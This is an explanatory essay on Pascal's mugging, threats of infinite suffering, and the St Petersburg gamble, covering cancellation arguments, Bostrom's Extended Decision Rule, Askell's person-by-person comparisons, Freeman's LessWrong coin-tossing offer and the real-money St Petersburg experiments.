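Pascal should therefore not assume that the reward for refusing matches the reward for paying. The man could secretly be testing whether people give in to bribes, but he has said nothing to suggest it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues, about threats, that there is no obvious reason why someone would want to torture people only if he does get the money.

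Other benefactors could also reward refusal, and the mugger's demand gives Pascal little reason to think such benefactors less likely. But others could just as well reward generosity to strangers. If these other possibilities cancel out exactly, the mugger's offer, even if much less probable than they are, makes paying the better choice. The many-muggers response succeeds only if the other possibilities favour refusal by at least enough to offset his offer.

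### When the two sides do not quite cancel

This is why Yudkowsky doubted that cancellation would protect his machine. He thought it easy to argue that the rewards of rival gods cancel, because infinities are featureless and all the same size. But a finite stake as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 lives magnifies any difference left after cancellation.

The table shows how large the promised reward must be for Pascal to break even when his credence that he will be rewarded for paying is 10⁻¹⁹.

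| Credence in the same reward for refusing | Difference, a − b | Promise at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ days |
| 90% of 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ days |
| 99.9999% of 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10²⁵ days |
| Exactly 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 | None |

If opposite promises almost cancel out, the mugger has to add six zeros to a finite reward. If the reward is a graded infinity, any real difference in his favour is enough to make Pascal pay. If the difference favours refusal, Pascal keeps his wallet, but he would also pay any finite sum to someone who could stop him from giving in. With an absorbing ∞, paying and refusing would tie.

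The Stranger accepts that perhaps Pascal should take the offer if the totals differ. But he argues that Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total to either side, even if some of the possibilities are in fact more likely than others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Hiller and Hasan cite, thinks similarly about extremely unlikely deities, and is not inclined to think that any particular act will improve or worsen his prospects with them as a group.

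If Pascal doesn't know which side is ahead, he can treat the difference as zero only if his uncertainty is balanced. Suppose he thinks that a − b is equally likely to be 10⁻²⁵ or −10⁻²⁵. The average is then zero, and expected utility depends only on the average, so he should ignore the mugger however large the promise. But if he is 51% confident that the difference is positive, the average is 2 × 10⁻²⁷, and a promise of more than 5 × 10²⁶ days makes paying the better option, even though he is almost completely ignorant of the sign.

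Such a balance is plausible when swapping the options would leave the evidence unchanged, as with the keys on the keyboard. Many unpredictable effects of ordinary choices are like this. A person who takes a different road to work may alter the weather decades later, but has no more reason to expect a storm from one road than from the other. Small errors in that judgement are harmless because a storm can do only limited damage, but even the smallest error matters when a mugger can name any stake.

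An agent that bases its credences on complexity has even less reason to expect a perfect balance. If "he rewards those who refuse" takes one more bit to describe than "he rewards those who pay", it starts out half as probable. The descriptions can differ in length even if the agent can't work out which is shorter.

Pascal could instead say that he has no precise credences here, and early in the dialogue the mugger offers to accept a range. Suppose Pascal can say only that a − b lies between −10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻²⁵, with no view about where. For a promise of 10³⁰ days, the value of paying then lies between about −100,000 and 100,000 units. If a − b were zero, the loss of the wallet, worth 1 unit, would be reason enough to refuse. With a range this wide, that 1 unit makes no difference, and Pascal has no clear reason either to pay or to refuse. He may be permitted to keep his money, but he can't show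 that the mugger is wrong to ask for it.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, matching them one by one has the same problem as Mennen's series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... Suppose every remote outcome of paying or refusing is worth 1 unit in expectation. Pascal can pair every outcome of paying with one of refusing and find the options equal, or he can set one outcome of paying aside, pair off the rest and find paying better by 1 unit. The Boss's offer has a divergent sum of this kind, so a one-to-one match does not prove that the two options are equally good. Hiller and Hasan would have to explain why one way of matching the outcomes is correct.

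Even if the opposite possibilities didn't fully cancel and paying the mugger still had positive expected value, that wouldn't make it the best use of the money. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, thinks there are good arguments that giving to the mugger has no higher expected utility than the alternatives. An agent could instead spend its five dollars on research, or on a charity with a tiny chance of producing an enormous benefit. This would protect the agent from the mugger if it found a better long shot than his offer, but it would still be spending its money on whatever long shot looked best.

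### Ignoring the outlandish

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Patrick Kaczmarek looks for a way to dismiss the mugger that does not depend on a perfect balance, and argues that even fanatics need not accept the mugger's offer. In his version, the mugger wants pocket change to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek compares this with a warlord's offer to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would take only the warlord's.

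Kaczmarek suggests that snow in Los Angeles differs from a working spell because the snow would be surprising but would fit our understanding of the world, while the spell would overturn it. A fair coin landing heads ten times in a row is also improbable without being far-fetched. He first proposes that an agent may ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to its model of the world.

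He then finds a problem with this. An agent may be divided between several models, as physicists are between string theory and loop quantum gravity. Suppose a device built in a garage would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is true. The disaster is unremarkable under string theory but absurd under loop quantum gravity. An agent that averages these two assessments might find the disaster far-fetched enough to ignore, but nobody who gives string theory a 50% chance should switch the device on.

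In another of his examples, an agent gives two rival models a credence of 49% each and a third model 2%. The rivals predict outcomes so far apart that both are too far-fetched on average, while the third model predicts an outcome between them that passes the test. The agent could then treat that outcome as certain, even though the model supporting it has a credence of only 2%.

Kaczmarek therefore reintroduces probability, but applies it to models instead of outcomes. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models that together receive a tiny share of the agent's credence. The agent may ignore such outcomes when deciding. Snow in Los Angeles is possible on the models that most people accept, so the warlord's offer still counts.

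The mugger can then no longer make up for an implausible story by promising more. Even if he starts modestly, he must eventually claim more than any individual could realistically do, and the agent may then ignore him. Kaczmarek does not say that this makes the agent immune to exploitation, since the warlord could be lying too.

Kaczmarek acknowledges a difficulty with permitting agents to ignore outlandish outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one of which pays twice as much as the other. If it ignores the larger prize but not the smaller one, it may choose the worse bet. Requiring the agent to ignore all outlandish prizes would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is inclined to let people pursue such prizes if they want to. The principle also needs a boundary between tiny and significant credence in a model, and an agent near that boundary could change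 its mind about an enormous stake after a very small change in its evidence.

Kaczmarek deliberately leaves infinite values out of his cases, and his principle is less secure when they are included. A stranger who threatens infinite suffering by magic seems outlandish to most people, so they may ignore him. But for a believer who gives a 30% credence to a God who damns the ungenerous, damnation is part of a serious model of the world, and a swindler dressed as a priest can demand money without claiming any powers of his own. The believer has to consider how likely this particular payment is to affect his fate, and because the stake is infinite, any real reduction in the risk is enough to make him pay.

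## A threat of infinite suffering

Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and says that if he doesn't get it, infinitely many people will suffer. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's muggers used finite stakes, so each had to name a number large enough to outweigh his victim's doubt. This stranger doesn't need to, because his stake is infinite.

An agent that thinks each person's suffering counts for at least some fixed amount, and that these amounts add up, can have infinite disvalue even if it has no special dread of infinity. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that such an agent can't reject infinite stakes the way Pascal's readers could. Someone who turns down Pascal's wager can say that she evidently doesn't want heaven infinitely much, and decision theory doesn't require her to. But for an agent that adds up suffering, infinitely many equal harms make an infinite total, however the agent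 feels about them.

### Choosing the less likely disaster

Start with an agent that uses a graded infinity but recognises only one size of infinite harm, which it values at −ω. As before, q and r are its credences that the harm will occur if it refuses and if it pays. If each dollar is worth 1 unit and the rest of the world is finite, the two options compare as follows:

- Refusing: −qω
- Paying: −rω − 5

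Paying is better than refusing by (q − r)ω − 5. If q is greater than r by any positive real number, this is infinite and the $5 makes no difference. If r is greater than or equal to q, the agent should refuse. The agent therefore chooses whichever act makes the infinite harm less likely, unless the two probabilities are equal or differ only by an infinitesimal, in which case finite costs can decide the choice.

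Bostrom arrives at nearly the same rule without using infinite numbers. His Extended Decision Rule scores each act by the agent's credence that, given the act, the world will contain infinite good and only finite bad, minus its credence that the world will contain infinite bad and only finite good. The agent chooses the act with the highest score. If several acts tie, it picks the one among them with the highest expected value, assuming that the world is finite. The rule extends Schlesinger's suggestion about Pascal's wager by counting the chance of an infinite penalty as well as an infinite reward. When no infinite good is at stake, an agent following the rule minimises the chance of infinite harm.

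Under either rule, the agent has reason to give up everything it owns to remove a 10⁻²⁰ chance of infinite suffering. Bostrom finds this disturbing. His rule would require an agent to destroy a million human species if that raised the probability of an infinite good by a tiny fraction of a percent.

Besides the size of the probability, such an agent overlooks differences between infinite outcomes. *On infinite ethics* describes an infinite fanatic who is trying to create an endless utopia and learns that she would instead create a single immortal lizard, barely conscious and slightly happy. Her decision doesn't change, since the lizard's happiness also adds up to infinity. Similarly, if the agent recognises only one size of infinite harm, a speck of dust in the eye of each of infinitely many people is as bad as torture for all of them. The mugger can therefore threaten whichever infinite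 harm the agent finds easiest to believe in, whereas a mugger with finite stakes often has to make his story less believable to make it more frightening.

### What else $5 could do

The rule covers every act open to the agent, not just paying or refusing. If the agent refuses, it still has $5, which it may be able to spend on something else that makes infinite suffering less likely. This alternative can be unlikely to work, as long as it reduces the probability by more than paying would. Kokotajlo raised this possibility for finite stakes, where the agent also has to compare the sizes of the benefits. If all infinite harms are the same size, the agent only has to compare the probabilities.

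Suppose that paying the stranger would lower the probability of infinite suffering by 10⁻²⁰, and that the best other use of the money would lower it by 10⁻¹⁵ for each dollar. These figures are only illustrative. The two benefits are:

- Paying the stranger: 10⁻²⁰ × ω
- Spending $5 elsewhere: 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ × ω

The money does 500,000 times more good elsewhere. The difference between the two benefits is infinite, so the agent has a stronger reason to refuse than any finite sum could give it. More generally, if the best alternative lowers the probability by s per dollar, the agent should pay $c only if q − r is greater than c × s. In this example, the stranger's offer is worth 10⁻²⁰ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ = $0.00001.

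The price therefore matters again. An agent that compared only paying with refusing would have given the stranger $5 million as readily as $5. Once it considers what the money could do elsewhere, it gives up some reduction in the probability of infinite suffering with each dollar it pays.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the agent needs only a rough idea of their ratio. Bostrom suggests looking for alternatives in the possibility that our descendants might discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. What we do now could slightly affect whether they gain that power and use it well. He notes that the chance of success can be very small, because it matters only relative to the chance from doing something else. *On infinite ethics* likewise concludes that the best current response to infinite stakes is to help civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future.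 It cautions against acting on stranger arguments now, such as by quitting a job in biological risk to help humanity break out of a simulation.

These suggestions are less clearly useful to an agent that cares mainly about preventing infinite suffering. A civilisation that dies out cannot create infinitely many victims, so helping it survive could raise or lower the probability of infinite suffering. The agent may do better to fund research into which effect is larger. Bostrom similarly thinks that his rule might make the study of infinite prospects a top priority, since even slight progress would be enormously valuable.

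The agent has kept its $5 from the stranger, but it can spend the money on lunch only if lunch helps it prevent infinite suffering. *On infinite ethics* describes an infinite fanatic who does everything for the sake of some infinite payoff, even kissing her children.

### Raising a stake that is already infinite

Bostrom's mugger responded to doubt by promising more. If this stranger doubles the number of victims, an agent that recognises only one size of infinite harm still values the outcome at −ω. To compete with the alternative, he needs a reduction in probability 500,000 times as large, which he can get only by changing what the agent believes.

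The stranger has more options if the agent thinks that some infinite harms are worse than others. On Ord's scale, for example, doubling the suffering on every day of an endless life doubles its disvalue. The stranger could then outweigh the alternative by threatening a harm with a disvalue of just over 500,000ω, or one of ω². Reducing the probability of the ω² harm by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10⁻²⁰ω², which is infinitely more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ω. Bostrom describes a version of his own rule with the same effect, in which larger infinities take absolute priority over smaller ones.

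The agent can give the same reply at the higher level. If harms of size ω² are possible, there may be other ways to make them less likely. Suppose research would lower their probability by 10⁻¹⁸ per dollar. Five dollars of research would then lower it by 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is 500 times the reduction the stranger offers, so the agent should refuse again. The stranger wins only if he can find a size of harm whose probability he can reduce by more than anyone else could for the same money.

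The mugger can always threaten a larger infinity of suffering. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set, including every infinite one, has more subsets than members, so there is no largest infinity. *On infinite ethics* observes that someone obsessed with infinite stakes has no good reason to stop at the smallest kind. This causes trouble for a rule that gives priority to the largest infinity. If the agent gives some credence to harms of every size, and its options differ at every size, there is no largest size at which to start comparing them.

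An agent could avoid all this by treating every infinite harm as equally bad. But it would then be indifferent between infinitely many people each getting a dust speck in the eye and all of them being tortured, and between one person's endless torment and that of infinitely many people.

### When the stranger can still get paid

The argument from better uses fails if the agent doesn't know of any. Then s is zero, and any reduction in the probability, however small, again justifies any finite sacrifice. The agent may simply never have looked for alternatives. Or the stranger may ask for something that, unlike money, has no obvious alternative use. Suppose he asks the agent to break a promise to a friend. If keeping the promise would do nothing to prevent infinite suffering, the agent should break it. Nearly every act has some slight effect on the distant future, but a clever mugger would choose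 a demand whose effect the agent could only guess.

The stranger could also fake evidence. As with the hole in the sky, a feat that only one fraud in a thousand could perform multiplies the agent's credence in the stranger's powers by about 1,000. The benefit of paying then rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁷, which is still less than the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ available elsewhere. But if the trick is unfamiliar and the agent thinks that only one fraud in ten million could do it, the benefit rises to 10⁻¹³, and the agent pays.

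Even so, the mugger can take only a limited amount. If the agent can reduce the probability of infinite suffering by 10⁻¹⁵ for each dollar it spends elsewhere, a reduction of 10⁻¹³ is worth $100, so it would refuse a demand for $101. An agent with no other way to reduce that probability would have handed over all its money.

A swindler might do better by posing as a cause the agent would prefer to fund. He could found an institute and claim that it lowers the probability of infinite suffering by 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar. If the agent believed him, it would give the institute all its money, since no other use would be nearly as valuable. The agent therefore has to investigate its preferred causes as carefully as it would investigate a mugger's claims.

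### A world that already contains infinitely many sufferers

So far the agent has assumed that without the stranger there would be only finite suffering. Modern cosmology makes this doubtful. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) cites strong evidence that the observable universe is flat. A flat universe may be infinite, although some flat shapes are finite. If space is infinite and every large enough region has some fixed chance of producing people, there are infinitely many people, and presumably infinitely many of them are suffering. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinite good and infinite bad in this way, and he thinks ours probably is.

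In such a world, carrying out the stranger's threat seems to add nothing to the total suffering. Suppose the existing sufferers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he adds another infinite group. We can then renumber the existing sufferers with the even numbers and give the new ones the odd numbers. The list is still 1, 2, 3 and so on, so by the ordinary way of comparing infinite sets there are as many sufferers as before, and if each suffers equally, the total hasn't changed.

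Bostrom calls the general problem infinitarian paralysis. If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, nothing a person does changes either total, so it makes no ethical difference whether she causes a genocide or prevents one. He thinks any theory with this implication must be wrong. The problem arises even if she is unsure whether the world is canonically infinite, because any positive credence that it is makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whatever she does.

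The Extended Decision Rule is meant to avoid paralysis. A canonically infinite world contains both infinite good and infinite bad, so it doesn't count towards either of the credences that the rule compares. The agent in effect sets that possibility aside and decides based on the others. Suppose it is 99% confident that the world is canonically infinite whatever it does. Then only the remaining 1% affects its decision, and the benefit of paying shrinks from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²². This still outweighs any finite cost. If the benefits of other uses of the money shrink in the same proportion, they are still 500,000 times better than paying.

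The agent still makes the same decision, but for a peculiar reason. It cares about the stranger's victims only because there may not already be infinitely many people like them. Bostrom similarly objects to his own rule because it makes the wrongness of genocide depend on a slight chance that the universe is finite. *On infinite ethics* considers a closely related view that classifies worlds by whether they contain infinite pleasure, infinite pain, both or neither. If a world already contains infinite pain, this view gives no reason to stop someone from adding infinitely many people who will suffer forever.

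### Comparing person by person

The agent can respond to paralysis by looking at what an act changes instead of at the total. In a world of infinitely many people, helping ten of them still helps ten people. *On infinite ethics* explains this idea with a phrase from the philosopher William MacAskill, that the size of the drop matters and not the size of the bucket. It gives the example of a button that creates another infinite group of suffering people once per second. People should avoid pressing it even by accident, whether or not someone has pressed it before.

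Askell works out this approach in detail. The Pareto principle covers people who exist either way. If some of them are better off in one world and none are worse off, that world is better. For new people she adds a principle called Malevolent Addition, under which adding people whose lives are not worth living makes the world worse if nobody else benefits, no matter how many such people there were already.

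To apply the idea to uncertain choices, she adapts the Weak People Criterion of the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. For every possible person, the agent calculates how much better off that person can expect to be if it pays than if it refuses, counting nonexistence as zero. If the sum of these differences is positive or grows to infinity, regardless of the order in which they are added, refusing is wrong.

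Suppose each of the stranger's infinitely many victims would lose 1 unit, and paying would lower the probability of this by 10⁻²⁰. Paying then gives each victim an expected gain of 10⁻²⁰ units. The sum of these gains is infinite, even after subtracting the $5 cost. If nobody else is affected, the threat is as powerful as it was in a finite world, even if the agent is certain that infinitely many people are already suffering.

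### When different people gain and lose

However, the criterion often gives no answer, as Askell shows with two cases. In the first, one act has a 10% chance of making an infinite group happy, and another has a 90% chance of making the same group happy. The second act gives everyone in the group an expected 0.8 units more, so the agent should choose it. In the second case, the first act has a 10% chance of making one infinite group happy, and the second has a 90% chance of making a different infinite group happy. The sum now contains infinitely many differences of 0.1 in favour of the first act and infinitely many of 0.9 in favour of the second. It can grow towards plus or minus infinity depending on the order of addition, so the criterion doesn't favour either act.

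This undermines the agent's best reply to the stranger. Paying him gives his victims an expected gain of 10⁻²⁰ each. Spending the $5 elsewhere might give everyone in some future infinite population an expected gain of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If these are different people, the criterion does not rank the second option higher, even though it is 500,000 times as likely to help. The agent can use the argument from better uses only if the alternative protects the people the stranger is threatening.

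The stranger faces the same difficulty. If there is even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that someone else would harm a different infinite group because the agent paid, the criterion no longer tells it to pay. The stranger can respond by including that second group in his threat. Its members would then face a 10⁻²⁰ risk if the agent refuses and a 10⁻⁴⁰ risk if it pays, so they too would be better off if it paid. Although he can't raise the number of victims above infinity, he can choose them so that nobody has a reason to object to the agent paying.

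Even the cost of paying may be infinite. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many people just like the agent, all facing the same demand. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should treat its choice as evidence of what those people will do. *On infinite ethics* points out that this makes every donation an infinite donation and every paper cut an infinity of pain. If the agent pays, it should expect infinitely many others to lose $5 as well. They are not the people the stranger is threatening, so the criterion again doesn't determine whether the agent should pay.

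When the infinite consequences can't be compared, the agent might compare only the finite ones and keep its $5. Askell shows that this approach can rank acts in a circle. She imagines someone who can cure 50 sick people, with a 10% chance that the cure will also change which of several infinite groups live happily in the future. The table gives the welfare of each group under four possible acts.

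| Group | Act A | Act B | Act C | Act D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 people (90% chance) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First infinite group (10% chance) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second infinite group (10% chance) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third infinite group (10% chance) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Act A cures the 50 people and B does not. Their infinite consequences are incomparable, because A is better for the third group and B is better for the other two. Suppose the finite benefit makes A the right choice. B is right when the alternative is C, because B gives the whole second group a chance of a better life and only 50 people stand to lose. C is right when the alternative is D, for the same reason that A is right when the alternative is B, since the two choices differ only in which people are in which position. But D is right when the alternative is A, because D is better for the second group and only the 50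 people stand to lose, so each act is the wrong choice when the alternative is a particular one of the others.

The circle depends on plausible assumptions. One is that it is wrong to put infinitely many people at risk for the sake of a finite number when no infinite group stands to lose from the safer choice. Another is that it doesn't matter which people are in which position. A third is that if A is the right choice over B, and B is the right choice over C, then A is the right choice over C. The argument also needs the acts in the table to be possible. Askell notes that it works just as well with other finite benefits in place of the cure, and keeping $5 would be one. An agent that uses the money to decide must therefore give up one of these assumptions.

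### The costs of making the threat count

An agent that treats some infinite outcomes as incomparable may also accept a sure loss. *On infinite ethics* gives a money pump that is easy to adapt to the stranger's threat. Suppose he says he will create two infinite groups, the As and the Bs, who will all suffer equally. He offers to leave out the Bs for $1, and the agent pays, since this spares the Bs and hurts nobody. He then offers to replace the As with a different infinite group, the Cs. A person-by-person comparison doesn't rank the two outcomes, so the agent is permitted to accept, and does. Finally, he offers to replace the Cs with the As and the Bs. The comparison doesn't rank these outcomes either, and the agent accepts again. It now faces the original threat and has lost $1.

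Unlike a single payment to a mugger, these trades leave the agent worse off even if the stranger is telling the truth. He doesn't need real powers, as long as the agent gives his story some credence. The agent could protect itself by remembering that it paid to spare the Bs and refusing any series of trades that brings them back. But it would then have to rank the Cs against the other groups, and according to the essay, there is no good reason to choose one ranking over another.

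Treating all three outcomes as equally bad would also stop the pump. A natural argument for this is that the As can be paired one to one with the As and Bs together, and everyone suffers equally. The argument relies on a principle that *On infinite ethics* calls agent-neutrality, under which two worlds are equally good if their people can be paired so that both members of each pair have the same welfare. But an agent that accepts this principle will not spend a cent to spare the Bs.

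Neutrality also conflicts with Pareto. Suppose that every fourth person in an infinite line has a good life, and someone could change this to every second person. Infinitely many people would benefit and nobody would lose, yet the people in the two worlds can be paired so that their welfare matches exactly, which makes the worlds equally good under neutrality. The essay reports that most writers give up neutrality. This lets the threat count, but it means that two worlds with the same pattern of welfare can differ in value because different people are in them.

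Another approach compares outcomes by the suffering inside a region of space as the region expands. *On infinite ethics* calls this expansionism and tentatively prefers it to the other options. If the stranger scatters his victims evenly among the people who already exist, every large region contains more suffering, so the threat counts. If he puts them in a separate universe whose locations don't correspond to ours, the method may not be able to compare the outcomes.

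Distance also matters a great deal under expansionism. In the essay's example, there is an infinite row of happy planets that will never interact. Pulling them all an inch closer together increases the happiness in a large enough region by more than any fixed amount, so it would justify adding any finite number of hellish worlds. A mugger could therefore threaten merely to move an infinite row of miserable planets an inch closer together. By the same reasoning, the agent should be willing to pay any finite price to prevent this, even though nobody on the planets would notice.

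Finally, the agent could return to Mennen's idea of weights with a finite total, and give the most weight to people whose locations have the shortest descriptions. *On infinite ethics* illustrates this with people in an infinite row of numbered rooms. The weights in its example add up to infinity, but the example also works with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One person at +1 in the first room then exactly offsets infinitely many people at −1 in the others.

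If everyone suffers equally, these weights make the stranger's threat finite. But he could make it infinite again by saying that each victim will suffer twice as much as the one before, because the suffering would then grow as fast as the weights shrink. To rule this out, the agent would have to set a limit on how much suffering a single location can contain. The essay discusses such a limit for momentary experiences but suggests that it avoids the problem instead of solving it.

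## The St Petersburg gamble, offered by a stranger and by an honest dealer

An offer can have infinite expected utility even if every possible outcome is finite. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy of sciences. A dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays the player $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on.

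The coin is practically certain to land heads eventually, and the prize is usually small. Three players in four win $4 or less. But the prize doubles with each toss while its probability halves, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value:

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

This sum grows without limit, so a player who maximises expected dollars should give up everything she owns for a single game.

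Bernoulli reported that most people would pay only a little, and explained this by saying that extra money matters less to people who already have more. If utility is the logarithm of the amount won, the gamble is worth only $4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. But the dealer can raise the prizes. If they are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The dealer can construct such a gamble for any agent whose utility has no upper bound.

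### A god who tosses coins

In 2011, Tim Freeman used the gamble in a Pascal's mugging of LessWrong readers. In his version, he claims to be a god who will toss the coin for anyone who sends him a dollar. If it lands tails N times before its first heads, he will change the universe so that its utility to the sender is at least D × 2ᴺ, where D is a fixed positive amount. Freeman admitted that the offer was false, but he argued that readers couldn't be certain of this, since he might be a god who was lying when he said so.

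The probability of N tails followed by heads is (½)ᴺ⁺¹, so the expected utility from that run is at least

(½)ᴺ⁺¹ × D × 2ᴺ = D/2

Every value of N adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many values, so the total is infinite. It is still infinite after the reader multiplies it by a credence of, say, 10⁻³⁰ that Freeman is a god and means to play. Bostrom's mugger had to learn Pascal's credence before he could name a large enough prize. Freeman doesn't need to know anyone's credence, because his game includes prizes of every size.

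If a reader sends a dollar and nothing happens, the same reasoning applies to the next dollar, so Freeman concluded that the reader should send him everything. This doesn't follow if ∞ is absorbing, because one dollar already buys infinite expected utility and a second can't increase it. Even refusing has infinite expected utility if the reader might change their mind later, as with mixed strategies in Pascal's wager. Freeman's conclusion requires the reader to consider what each dollar would add instead of comparing totals.

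Freeman gave an address for payments and promised not to spend the money on anything his readers would find especially valuable, so that nobody would pay for charitable reasons. By 7 June 2011, he had received nothing. One reader reported that a girlfriend had agreed to send $1, but the reader was locked out of PayPal and couldn't send it. She had planned to spend the dollar on soda and thought she would be better off without it, so her reason had nothing to do with Freeman's powers.

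Freeman wanted to show that his readers had bounded utility. He acknowledged that they might not be maximising expected utility, or might have found a flaw in his argument. The lack of payments is equally consistent with all three explanations. A reader could also have thought that the dollar would do more good elsewhere. People learn to refuse offers like this without calculating anything, and one reader compared Freeman's offer to emails promising a share of a Nigerian fortune. The readers' refusal is therefore very weak evidence of what an ideal agent with unbounded utility would do.

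### Doubting the larger prizes more

One reader replied that the sum is infinite only if Freeman is as likely to be able to provide the huge prizes as the small ones. Let the credence that he can grant a utility of at least D × 2ᴺ be 4⁻ᴺ. The run with N tails then adds (D/2) × 4⁻ᴺ, and the total is

(D/2) × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + ...) = 2D/3

If D is the value of a dollar, the game is worth about 67 cents, even to someone who is sure that Freeman would play honestly to the limit of his powers. The rule assigns a credence of 1 to his being able to provide the smallest prize, which is reasonable. Another reader pointed out that almost anyone can provide a small amount of utility, which is how most people earn a living. The claim to be able to provide arbitrarily large amounts is implausible.

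Credence could fall more slowly and still make this sum finite, because the coin already makes the larger prizes less likely. For example, if the agent's credence that Freeman can provide a prize of D × 2ᴺ is 1/(N + 1)², the game is worth about 0.82D. But Freeman could then offer prizes that grow eightfold with each tails instead of doubling, and the sum would be infinite again. An agent is safe from any such change if its credence falls at least as fast as the prize grows, the same rule that protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger. Each run then adds at most D times its probability, and the probabilities of all the runs add up to 1, so the game is worth at most D.

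The reader's rule implies that Freeman has no chance of having unlimited power, since that probability would have to be below 4⁻ᴺ for every N. The reader accepted this. He saw why nobody should give zero credence to an ordinary claim, such as that a garage contains an invisible dragon, but saw no such reason here. This zero is easier to defend than most, because it doesn't rule out any particular finite power, and evidence could still persuade the agent that Freeman can grant a very large prize. But Pascal's Revenge applies too, since even a 10⁻³⁰ credence that Freeman has unlimited power and will play makes the total infinite again.

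### Playing for real money

Nobody can offer the full gamble, because no dealer could pay every possible prize. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) show in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* that if a dealer can pay at most 2²⁵ dollars, or about $33.6 million, the gamble has an expected value of only $26, so refusing to pay a fortune for it is not paradoxical.

They therefore tested a shortened version with 30 people at the University of Magdeburg in 2007. Each person could buy any of nine bets with their own money. A bet with a maximum of N tosses paid the usual prize in euros if the coin landed heads within N tosses, and otherwise nothing. Its expected value was €N and its price was 25 cents less, so anyone who maximised expected money would have bought all nine. After the participants had decided, the experimenters drew one of the nine bets at random and carried out each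 person's decision on it.

| Maximum tosses | Price | Largest prize | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 80% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 53% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 27% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 17% |

Participants refused 47% of the bets, and 26 of the 30 refused at least one. Cox and colleagues also used these choices to estimate how often participants chose by mistake. With a single error rate for all nine bets, they estimated that 48% of participants were not risk neutral. The estimate rose to 77% when they used one error rate for the four cheapest bets and another for the other five.

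The most expensive bet made a profit for the buyer only about 12% of the time, which may be why so few people wanted it. Bernoulli's explanation doesn't fit well at these stakes. Someone with logarithmic utility and €2,000 in wealth should have accepted all nine bets, because losing €8.75 would hardly change what a euro was worth to them.

In a later experiment, reported in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues turned the prizes into losses. They reasoned that people who treat small probabilities as zero should then be more willing to gamble, since they would ignore the worst losses. They found that neither this habit nor the declining value of additional money could explain the paradox. People may also value a series of coin tosses differently from a list of prizes with the same probabilities. Kaivanto and Kroll (2014) tested this possibility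 in three more real-money experiments, reported in *Alternation bias and reduction in St. Petersburg gambles*.

These experiments measure how people feel about losing a few euros. An agent with unbounded utility might also refuse a bet that costs less than its expected payout, because its utility need not be proportional to money. To study the separate question of whether such an agent's preferences make sense, philosophers have imagined a dealer who can pay any prize and always tells the truth.

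### A ticket with no right price

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a woman named Lin who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a genuine St Petersburg gamble. A version that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if none lands heads, is worth exactly $n to her. The full gamble is better than every shortened version, so her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

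But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. If Lin had something worth more to her than any amount of money, such as true love, she would certainly lose by trading it for the ticket. The ticket is therefore better than every finite sum and worse than anything infinitely good, and no outcome lies between the finite sums and the infinite goods. A graded infinity doesn't help, because whatever infinite value Lin gives the ticket, an outcome certain to have that value would be better than the ticket.

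### Paying not to know

Suppose a dealer tells Lin that her ticket, A, will pay $16. He then offers to trade her a new ticket, B, for A and $100. B is for a gamble with a different coin and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she accepts. She would also accept if A were going to pay $16 million. If the dealer then tells her what B will pay, she will trade B and another $100 for a third ticket. As long as he keeps making these offers, she will keep paying and never collect a prize.

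Before the dealer tells Lin anything, A and B are equally good, so B minus $100 is worse than A. But she knows that if she listens to him, she will end up with B minus $100 whatever A pays. So she would pay him $50 to leave without telling her what A pays.

| What Lin could do | What she ends up with | Rank before she hears the result |
|---|---|---|
| Listen and keep her ticket | A | Best |
| Pay the dealer to leave | A minus $50 | Second |
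| Listen and swap | B minus $100 | Worst |

Paying him to leave makes her $50 poorer than if she had listened and kept her ticket. Unlike a payment to a mugger, this is a sure loss. The dealer hasn't deceived her, and he only needs to be able to tell her the truth.

Russell and Isaacs also show that Lin can lose money if she doesn't look ahead. In their main story, a stranger in Long Beach offers her B and $100 for A, and she spends $50 on a taxi to make the exchange. While standing on his porch, she learns that B will pay only $16. A is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B was going to pay.

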